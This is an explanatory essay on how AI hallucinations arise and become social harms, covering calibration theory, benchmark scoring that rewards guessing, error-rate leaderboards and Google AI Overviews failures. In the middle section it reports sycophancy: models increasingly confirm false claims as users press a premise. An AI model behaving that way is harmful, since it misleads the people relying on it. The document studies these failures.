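# How AI errors become social harms

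## AI errors, collective harms and the steps between them

AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language sometimes state falsehoods, usually without anyone intending it. Most of these errors have no consequences. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Anqi Shao, 2025) opens with an example from February 2025, when AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above Google's search results, presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. This error probably harmed no one. Later that year, police in Birmingham, England, relied on a false AI answer when they argued for keeping a visiting club's football fans out of a match. Their argument concerned a whole group of people, few of whom are likely to have seen the answer.

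The two differ partly in plausibility, since hardly anyone will act on the belief that bees run their laptop. But a wrong birthday is plausible and still mostly harmless. The larger difference is what happened after the system produced the answer: who saw it, whether they believed it, what power they had to act on it, and whether anyone checked it.

### Errors that nobody intended

Here, an AI error is a false or unsupported statement that an AI system produces without anyone intending it to deceive. "Hallucination" has a narrower meaning, in which the system invents something, such as an event, a source or a quotation, and presents it as fact. Many writers use the word more loosely. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) applies it to any false, misleading or inaccurate claim that a system presents as fact. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) ties it to a mismatch with the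 model's training data or input, and lists "confabulation" as the corresponding term used by NIST, the US standards body.

The bee example shows why the narrower use of "hallucination" is worth keeping. Shao calls the answer a hallucination, but Google's system didn't invent anything. It repeated a joke it found on the web. *Beyond Misinformation* (2025), an earlier draft of Shao's essay, borrows a distinction from computer science between faithfulness errors, where the text departs from the source it is supposed to reflect, and factualness errors, where it departs from established knowledge. The bee answer was a factualness error but not a faithfulness error, so checking whether the linked page supported it would not have caught the problem.

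Shao defines misinformation as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever its author intended, and disinformation as misinformation that someone made false on purpose. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues draw much the same distinction in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023). By these definitions, a false AI answer is misinformation from the start and becomes disinformation only if someone who knows it is false passes it on to deceive others.

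Shao, a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues that hallucinations are nevertheless a distinct kind of misinformation. Researchers usually attribute human falsehoods to cognitive bias, motivated reasoning or the wish to deceive. The usual remedies, such as fact-checking and "accuracy nudges" (reminders to consider whether a claim is true), often presuppose that the communicator has intentions. A language model strings together likely words and, on Shao's account, has no beliefs to correct or motives to expose.

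Lack of intent alone doesn't justify putting hallucinations in a separate category from misinformation, because honest people also spread falsehoods without meaning to, and Shao's own definition of misinformation includes them. A better argument is that someone who is honestly mistaken holds a belief, and others can ask where it came from. A hallucination often has no identifiable author to ask, and Shao suspects that people challenge it less for this reason. She also suspects, but does not claim to show, that hallucinations are unusually persuasive. So for now, the case for a separate category rests on how the errors arise, and whether readers treat them differently from human mistakes is an empirical question.

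Shao organises such questions using the terms supply and demand. Supply is how the false message comes about, and under it she lists topics on which no settled knowledge exists, knowledge that never reached the model, the opacity of training, and filters that miss subtle errors. Demand is how people interpret the message and react to it, from individual readers who trust fluent prose, to groups that pass a claim around, to institutions whose safeguards assume a human source.

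Shao also uses the "Swiss cheese" model from risk analysis to describe the supply side. Each layer of defence is a slice with holes, and an error gets through when the holes line up. Her slices are the training data (in which she includes documents fetched from the web), the training process, and the gatekeeping that should catch bad output. In the bee case, a joke page was the hole in the data, and no filter stopped the resulting error.

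All three slices act before the output reaches the reader. An editor who looks up a quotation and a court clerk who looks up a precedent are also slices, and these later ones probably matter more for social harm. The holes in the slices are not independent. For example, a data void is a topic with so little published about it that one poor source can determine the answer. It leaves the model short of good material and the human checker with nothing to check against.

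Shao calls the framework provisional, mainly because supply and demand can overlap when user and model produce a falsehood together. Vague or conflicting prompts make hallucinations more likely. For example, if someone asks a chatbot why a certain match ended in a riot, and the match never took place, the user has supplied a false premise and the model may invent details to fit it. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *The AI Risk Repository*, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks by whether a human or an AI system caused them. In 21% of the risks they coded, the cause was unclear or lay in the interaction between the two, and the frameworks rarely included a theory of that interaction.

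### Harm to one person, to many, and to something shared

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) treats harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and sorts harms by whose interest is set back. One of her examples is a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. If the system leads to wrongful discrimination against one man, he suffers individual harm. Collective harm, for Smuha, is the sum of the individual harms to everyone in his position. Societal harm goes beyond that sum, because even people the system never scans have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and the biased system sets back that interest too.

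Smuha wrote before chatbots were widely used, and her main examples (facial recognition, voter manipulation and automated help with official decisions) are not about false statements as such, but her scheme applies to false statements fairly easily. When a lawyer cites a precedent that a chatbot made up, the client may lose. Clients of other careless lawyers may lose as well, and even people who never go to court have a stake in judges deciding cases on real law. Here, "collective harm" means harm to a group, an institution or a shared resource such as public knowledge, beyond the loss to any one person. This is broader than Smuha's definition and includes what she calls societal harm.

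Shelby and colleagues divide the field differently. From a review of 172 articles and frameworks they arrive at five types of harm:

- representational harms, which reinforce demeaning or stereotyped pictures of social groups
- allocative harms, which deprive people of money or opportunities
- quality-of-service harms, where a system works worse for some groups than for others
- interpersonal harms, including harassment, lost privacy and damage to health
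- societal harms, among them "information harms" such as misinformation

One false statement can cause several of these harms at once. A made-up claim about a minority demeans its members, and if a welfare office acts on the claim, they lose money too. Shelby and colleagues describe societal harms as indirect, downstream and not necessarily the product of any single incident. Their account is only partly independent support for Smuha's, since they borrow her phrase about the "widespread, repetitive or accumulative character" of the practices that cause such harm.

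In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) offer four criteria for when a local error becomes a general problem: the scale of the damage, whether the collective loss exceeds the sum of individual losses, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the affected systems are so entangled that failures cascade unpredictably. A wrong birthday stays local. They say a grave wrong to one person, such as ChatGPT's false linking of a Norwegian man to child murder, may also stay local as long as such cases remain exceptional. But they count hallucinations in general as a systemic risk, because at scale these could erode people's trust in sources of information and leave them without a shared set of facts.

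Hacker and colleagues give a useful account of what would make errors systemic, but weaker evidence that they already are. They reason from how the systems work and how widely people use them, and do not measure any loss of trust. Such a loss may be hard to measure in principle. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, call the output of language models "careless speech" and argue that its harms are subtle, immaterial and difficult to measure over time. They may well be right, but a harm that is hard to measure is also hard to rule out, which is a reason to treat the claim with caution.

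The law handles individual harms more easily than collective ones. *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (Cai, 2026) reports that courts in China, Germany and the United States have begun to decide who is responsible for a hallucination. Smuha is concerned with harms for which no one brings a claim. She points out that under EU law a person must in principle show that their rights were infringed or that they were individually harmed, and when the damage is cumulative, each person's share may be too small to be worth a lawsuit.

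### Six steps and four groups of factors

An AI error may pass through six steps before it causes harm. Shao collected two of the examples below, the airline and the medical transcript. The news site is News-USA Today. Josh Richman (2026) writes on Techdirt that within two months it quoted at least five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

| Step | What happens | Illustration |
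| --- | --- | --- |
| Generation | An AI system produces the false statement | Google's system writes that tiny bees power computers |
| Exposure | The statement appears before a person or another system | A searcher finds the summary above the usual links |
| Acceptance | The reader believes it or acts on it | A customer takes the word of Air Canada's chatbot on bereavement fares |
| Spread | Someone, or some system, passes it on | A news site quotes experts who do not exist |
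| Lasting record | It enters a source that others consult later | OpenAI's Whisper software adds invented content to the transcript of a medical conversation |
| Harm | A person, a group, an institution or a shared resource is worse off | A man's name becomes linked to a murder |

These steps don't always happen in the same order. A transcript can be filed before anyone reads it, so the lasting record precedes exposure. A record can also lead back to generation if developers later train a model on it. People can also be exposed without noticing. Shao cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features, but only 64% recognised that they had.

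Amplification, as distinct from spread, is anything that makes an error reach more people or carry more weight than it did when the system generated it. For example, a search engine exposes more people to the error, while a judge who signs an order containing it gives it more weight, even if few people read the order.

Whether an error gets from one step to the next depends on four groups of factors. Technical factors concern the model and retrieval, the fetching of documents for the model to use, which is how the joke page about bees got in. User factors are the reader's knowledge, trust and motives. Shao notes that even digitally literate people often judge by surface cues. Content factors are the form and topic of the claim. In one test that Shao cites, limited to scientific topics with a broad consensus, ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references, while earlier studies had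 found considerably higher rates. Environmental factors are the platform, the institution, the law and the time available. Hacker and colleagues, for instance, interpret the EU's Digital Services Act as covering hallucinations only where a very large platform or search engine, with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, has built generative AI into its service.

Any of these can stop an error as well as carry it. The grouping resembles the definition of a "sociotechnical failure mode" in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, which refers to the technical system, its creators or users, and the social structures around it. Content is a separate group because two claims from the same model, read by the same person in the same office, can have very different outcomes. The groups overlap, though. A data void, for example, is a fact about the topic that appears as a retrieval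 failure.

### When the reaction does the damage

The harms described so far occur because people believe an error. Harm can also come from how people respond to a danger once they hear of it. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes cause great alarm and heavy losses. In its account, news of a hazard travels through "stations", such as scientists, the news media, public agencies, activist groups and circles of friends. Each station filters the signal, interprets it and passes it on, stronger or weaker than before. Much depends on how much information there is, how disputed and dramatic it is, and what associations it calls up. People and institutions then respond, and their responses also affect others who had nothing to do with the original event.

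The main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor. The released radioactivity was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the utility that ran the plant and brought stricter regulation and wider opposition to nuclear power. Operators around the world also began to shut down and restart their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation. In a smaller case, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination and ordered it incinerated. Worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by over 25%, regardless of who had made it.

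The opposite process, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation, occurs when the public takes little interest in a serious danger, such as radon gas in houses.

AI errors can enter this process in two ways. First, they can be false news about some other hazard. As early as 1988, Kasperson and colleagues warned that erroneous sources with ready access to the mass media could give minor events large social impacts. Second, AI errors can be the hazard themselves. If a few well-publicised hallucinations lead readers to distrust accurate work, or oblige every careful lawyer to take hours to prove that her citations are real, the reaction is part of the harm. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a roughly similar pattern in talk about AI risk, where concern appears to grow as users point one another to what others are saying. Attenuation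 is just as relevant, since Wachter and colleagues are concerned with a stream of small errors that nobody finds alarming.

Borrowing from this framework requires care because its "amplification" concerns the public's experience of a risk, whereas amplification of an AI error concerns the reach and weight of a false statement. Kasperson and colleagues also refuse to separate "true" risk from socially distorted risk, but that position should not extend to the statement itself, which is false however people feel about it. They called the framework "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict anything. Some experimental support came later. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe work by Moussaïd and colleagues in which perceived risk grew as a message about a controversial topic passed along a chain of people. Surveys have since applied the framework to AI.

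### What would have happened anyway

The harm an AI error causes is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the error. This counterfactual standard applies to every case that follows. If the authorities in Birmingham would have kept the fans out on other grounds, the false answer did the fans little harm, though it was still a serious failure of police work.

The measured effect of a false AI answer depends on the baseline chosen for comparison. Without the false answer, a reader might have got a correct answer from the same chatbot, found an equally wrong web page, or given up. People also made mistakes with search engines and libraries long before chatbots existed. In an experiment, researchers can set the baseline by giving a control group no AI answer or a correct one. In a formal model, they can set the error to zero and run the model again. For a real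 incident, they have only documents and testimony about what else the people involved knew and would have done.

Smuha's account of societal harm explains why harm from AI errors is harder to establish as it gets larger. The damage appears late, accumulates from many small acts, and has many contributors. Hardly any single false sentence changes what a society believes, so testing each error separately could show no effect in every case, even if a million errors together did real damage. Cumulative harm has to be measured against a world without the whole stream of errors, which nobody can observe. The test also shows no effect when a second mistake would have led to the same result, even though the AI error was part of what actually happened. Proof that someone relied on a false answer therefore shows that they accepted it, but showing harm takes separate evidence about what would have happened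 otherwise.

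## A wrong birthday: why language models state false things

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of a false answer in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, in day-month format, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

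Someone who asked three times would notice a problem that a single date in exactly the requested format would not reveal.

### Learning which word comes next

A language model starts out as a program that predicts text. Developers split a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable next time. Developers call this stage pretraining and the resulting model a base model. To write, the model picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

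The usual penalty in pretraining is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for a probability of 1%. Because confident mistakes incur large penalties, a model does best when its probabilities match how often things happen. Statisticians call this calibration. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

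A language model trained on many sentences about people's birthdays learns that a date follows "Adam Kalai was born on". But if the training text never gives Kalai's birthday, the model can do no better than spread its probability over the days of the year, and the date it draws will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. False training data add further errors, but this one would happen even if every sentence in the training data were true.

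### Generating statements and judging them

Kalai and colleagues generalise from the birthday example by comparing writing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that if a calibrated model is bad at judging validity, it must also be bad at writing valid statements.

Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into valid ones and errors. Then set a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. Its verdict on a statement is "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The result is:

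error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

Here δ (delta) measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model's own output is above the cut-off and how often real text is.

The proof covers both ways of misjudging a statement. If the model classifies an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above the cut-off, so it will generate the error with a probability at least twice the error's weight in the test. If the model classifies valid statements as errors, it gives each of them a probability below the cut-off. A calibrated model gives everything below the cut-off about the same total probability as it has in real text. The few valid statements there can account for only a little of that total, so the rest falls on errors.

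For one unknown birthday, one date is valid and 364 are errors. A model that has not learned the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its error rate in judging is 50%. The formula then gives an error rate in writing of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%. If the model has learned the birthday well, its error rate in judging is zero, and the formula allows an error rate of zero in writing.

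The comparison is useful because statisticians already know a lot about why classifiers fail. Base models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. Models can also fail on a task that has a pattern if they represent it badly. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it receives the word as a few tokens and not as letters. DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word out and found one D.

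For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on a base model's hallucination rate from the training data alone. The rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound uses facts the model has seen once because their share indicates how many facts it has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Similarly, if a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species caught only once, the next butterfly has roughly a one-in-five chance of being a new species. The exact bound also subtracts terms for sample size and any miscalibration. For a hundred million training examples, the sample-size terms come to about two percentage points, which lowers the bound from 20% to 18% before miscalibration is subtracted.

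Kalai and Vempala had already proved a version of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), without questions or the option of saying "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that their framework doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones. A "fact" is whatever the source of the training text can contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but assumes that the training text contains no errors.

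The bound fits some cases better than others. Country capitals appear often in training data, and models rarely get them wrong. Titles of books and articles also tend to appear many times, on publishers' pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists, but models have often invented references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues acknowledge this in the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If they are right, facts seen only once are not the main explanation for invented references, one of the most troublesome kinds of hallucination.

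### Why later training rewards guessing

Pretraining explains where the three birthdays came from, but not why DeepSeek-V3 gave any date when it was asked for one only if it knew. After pretraining, developers train chatbots further, for example on human ratings of their answers, partly to reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models make this harder.

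Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the paper, applies this scoring to the birthday. A guess of 10 September has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has no chance, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses scores higher. Of ten popular benchmarks in the 2025 paper, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it got over three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

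With a penalty for errors, guessing raises the average score only when the guess is likely enough to be right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and no answer scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points on average, which is above zero only when p is above 75%. With no penalty, the average is p, so guessing scores better than not answering whenever p is above zero.

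| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Average score at 60% confidence | Average score for a random birthday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −8.97 |

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave would have failed this check. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would leave it out. With a penalty of 1 per error, however, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52. When the question stated the scoring rule, a version of the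 safeguard improved all four models' scores, with or without a penalty.

This shows that the usual scoring counts against a safeguard that works. It does not show that the scoring caused the guessing, because the experiment did not train any model under a different rule. Developers can also optimise for something else, and GPT-5-mini already declined often when most benchmarks gave it no credit for doing so. Telling a model the stakes is not enough either. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so declining every question would have earned them a higher score.

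### Questions that invite errors

The wording of a question also affects how likely an error is. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. The topic is rare, and the question is vague because it doesn't mention a field. A good human assistant would have asked which field the user meant.

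Questions with a false premise are common. About a quarter of the real questions from a Reddit forum used in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) assume something false, and the models tested answered these as fluently as the sound ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examines a small model that runs on users' own devices. Given 110 questions with false premises, such as a question about a property of something that doesn't exist, the model invented an answer to 69.1%. It could decline questions and did so selectively, declining the other 30.9% of the false-premise questions but only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones.

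Part of the trouble is a tendency to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, measured how much the strength of a premise matters. They took about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge and phrased each as five queries, from a neutral question to a demand for a report confirming the claim. A second model judged whether each response agreed with the claim. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators well (an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect). These are the shares of accurate responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its reasoning switched on:

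| Form of the query | Example | Accurate on false claims | Accurate on true claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | Is the Great Sphinx east of the Nile? | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Mild premise | I've heard that it is; can you tell me more? | 79.2% | 84.0% |
| Firm premise | It is widely accepted that it is; what is the evidence? | 76.4% | 86.1% |
| Request for an article | Could you help me write an article confirming it? | 70.3% | 88.9% |
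| Demand for a report | Compile a report confirming it. | 58.8% | 91.4% |

As the wording became stronger, the model agreed with the user more often, so its accuracy rose on true claims and fell on false ones. The rise indicates that the model hadn't lost knowledge. Reasoning reduced the effect but didn't remove it. With reasoning switched off, accuracy on false claims fell from 82.9% to 45.3%.

The last two rows probably overstate the problem for ordinary questions, because those users explicitly ask for a one-sided report. The drop of about five points between the neutral question and the mild premise is better evidence, since the user with the mild premise only wants to know more. The tested models also date from 2025, and other models wrote most of the queries.

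Developers can train models to challenge nonsensical questions. Arena, a site that compares AI models, asked more than 80 of them 100 such questions in a test called BullshitBench. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models challenged the premise far more often than other developers' models, which Arena attributes to training choices rather than size or reasoning. One of the three AI judges was a Claude model, but one judge's bias is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

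### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) argues that hallucination is unavoidable in principle, even if training can change how often a model challenges or declines a question. The argument relies on theorems by Xu and colleagues, who use diagonalisation, a method from the theory of computation. They list every state that a model can reach in training, alongside a list of questions. They then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first state's output, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second state's output, and so on. Every state therefore gets at least one question wrong. In a stronger version of the proof, every state gets infinitely many questions wrong.

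Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates. It could answer questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else. It would correctly give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it would never invent a birthday. In their view, hallucination is inevitable only for base models, because these have to match the text they learned from. A model that always declined to answer would match that text very badly, so δ in their formula would be large and the bound would no longer imply any errors.

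The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output for each question, so if that output is a date, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. Their proof that no model can answer everything correctly relies on a set of correct answers constructed so that the model will get some wrong. It doesn't show that a model must state falsehoods about the actual world. If hallucination means inventing something and presenting it as fact, a model can avoid it by saying "I don't know".

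Few people would want a chatbot that declines nearly everything, though. In practice, a model needs to avoid false answers without giving up too many useful ones, which depends on how well it can tell the two apart. Some models now do this well on questions close to the birthday example. Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own biography, which he could check from memory, and found that several, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, invented nothing. One man's biography is a small test, however. Searching the web also helps, but Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing, and a search may also turn up a single bad source.

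### Error rates in late 2026

The best independent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests how well models recall facts in fields such as law, health, business and software, and whether they decline to answer when they don't know. As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The model was therefore wrong on about 12% of questions and gave a partial answer or none on about 9%.

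Artificial Analysis defines "hallucination rate" differently, as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%. The same calculation gives roughly 57% (12 out of 21) for Claude Fable 5.2. When Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not, while the two Gemini models almost always decline to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third, which shows that a low rate reflects how readily a model declines to answer and is little indication of how much it knows.

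OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra is 4.2%, against 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that the published rates fell to 2% and 9.4%, then returned to their original values, within about a day of the September launch. Two Stanford researchers told her that the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions.

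| Figure | What it measures | Latest result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (Artificial Analysis) | Right answers as a share of all questions | Claude Fable 5.2: 79% |
| Net score (Artificial Analysis) | Percentage right minus percentage wrong | Claude Fable 5.2: 67 |
| Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) | Wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon: 4%; Claude Fable 5.2: about 57% |
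| Hallucination rate (OpenAI) | Not explained in detail | GPT-6 Astra: 4.2% |

The similar figures for GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini models are therefore not comparable. Which model is safest also depends on how much harm an error does. If each right answer adds 1 point and each wrong answer subtracts 3, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 36 = 43 points per 100 questions. An imaginary model that got only 50% right, with a hallucination rate of 4%, would be wrong on 2% of all questions and score 44. With a penalty of 9, Claude Fable 5.2 would fall to −29 and the imaginary model to 32.

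On the whole, models have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. An intermediate snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* shows GPT-6 Astra in first place with 44. The top score has since risen to 67, even though the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, a change that lowered most models' scores.

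A model's average error rate can fall while the remaining errors stay just as dangerous. The average depends on the mix of questions, and a model can improve a lot on well-documented subjects while still failing on the obscure person or local event that a particular user asks about. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. The on-device model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* was close to 100% confident almost regardless of whether it was right, so its confidence was no help in spotting errors. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning made models more accurate overall but also more decisive, including when they were wrong. They read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported false claims. The reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of them, yet the conclusions tended to be coherent and confident.

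Suppose one system makes ten errors per hundred answers and marks seven of them as doubtful, while a newer one makes five and marks none. The newer system has half the error rate, but its users see five unmarked errors instead of three. A test that sorts answers only into right, wrong and declined would rank the newer system as safer.

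## Google's AI Overviews: a small error rate across billions of searches

AI Overviews may bring unmarked errors to more people than any other AI product. Small print under every answer warns that AI can make mistakes, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) call the feature arguably the most widely encountered use of generative AI. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of the feature's medical answers, puts Google's search audience at 2.5 billion people a month. With so many users, even a low error rate produces many errors. In April 2026 the New York Times estimated the number at tens of millions an hour, but that figure depends on several things that nobody outside Google can measure well.

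### How an overview comes about

Google shows an overview for only some queries, more often for long ones. In Pew Research Center browsing data from March 2025, 18% of all Google searches produced an AI summary, but the share was 8% for searches of one or two words and 53% for those of ten words or more. Searches that began with a word such as "who" or "when" produced one 60% of the time, according to Fortune (2025). The feature has since spread, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) cites two analytics firms' estimates of 43% and 48% of all queries for July 2026.

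To produce an overview, Google's systems fetch pages from its web index, and a language model writes a summary of them with links. Google places this summary above the ordinary results. Google's *AI Overviews*, a company post from shortly after the US launch in 2024, says the feature was built "to only show information that is backed up by top web results", and so overviews generally don't "hallucinate". The company attributed most errors to misread queries, misread language on web pages and a lack of good pages on the topic. Errors do arise in these ways, but some overviews also contain invented information.

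Retrieval errors are most visible in data voids, such as the question of how many rocks to eat. Before 2024, practically nobody had asked Google this, and hardly any serious pages discuss it. However, a geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject on its website, and the AI Overview repeated its advice. The suggestion to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza came from a forum joke. Google then limited the use of satire and user-generated content in its overviews.

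Data voids, which are topics that few web pages cover, remained. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcaster, later filled one on purpose with a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, in which he had beaten other technology journalists. A day later, Google listed him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists and cited his victory. Google calls such searches unrealistic. That is fair for this example, but people do search for small firms and little-known people, and those topics can also have few pages.

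AI Overviews often cite sources, but poor ones. When asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times article, describes the three links under the answer: a Facebook post by Marley's daughter that didn't mention the opening date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

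In other cases retrieval works but the summary is wrong. One early overview presented Barack Obama as a Muslim. Domus' *How's Google's AI-powered search, Overviews, performing?* (2024) reports that the source was an academic paper that debunked the claim but had a provocative question as its title. When asked when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the institution's list of members, which includes him, but stated there was no record of his induction. These are faithfulness errors, and a reader who opened the link could catch them. The rock answer matched its source, so opening the link would help only a reader who recognised that the source was a joke.

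Better sources alone would probably not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues found that a source's quality had little to do with whether it supported the overview's text. They also found that the websites overviews cite are on average more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results, and that nearly 30% of the cited websites don't appear on that page.

An AI Overview's position on the page can make an error worse or easier to notice. Late in 2025, Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. In the overview, he read that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death. Punwasi noticed the mistake because a Daily Mail headline about the death was directly underneath, but someone who read only the overview would have missed it.

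### What Oumi measured

Oumi, an AI start-up, tested AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the procedure. An automated browser entered the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, the factual benchmark on which OpenAI's models had tended to guess, and took a screenshot of each overview. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared each overview's answer with the benchmark's. Then HallOumi++, Oumi's own model, checked each sentence against the passages the overview linked to.

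In October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the answers to the hardest questions, 85% of the overviews were correct. In February 2026, with Gemini 3, 91% were. Over the same period, the Times reported, the share of correct answers that were not grounded, meaning that the linked sources did not support what the text stated, rose from 37% to 56%.

Webb's account shows that these figures are based on fewer answers than the 4,326 searches. Oumi could score an overview only if it could find every linked passage, which left 1,609 overviews for Gemini 3. The comparison of the two models' grounding covers 158 questions.

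| Overviews scored | Correct and fully supported | Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | Incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2, 158 matched questions | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 3, the same 158 questions | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3, all 1,609 usable answers | 39% | 52% | 9% |

So 37% and 56% are shares of all the answers in the comparison. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. Both measures rise, and a 19-point rise on identical questions is unlikely to be chance. The gain in accuracy on those questions is about eight answers, which might be chance.

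"Unsupported" is also a strict label here. If an overview gives the right year but adds one detail that the linked passages lack, the whole answer counts as unsupported. When claims were counted individually, the linked passages supported 67% of them. Xu and colleagues split overviews into 98,020 claims and found that only 11.0% were unsupported by the cited pages.

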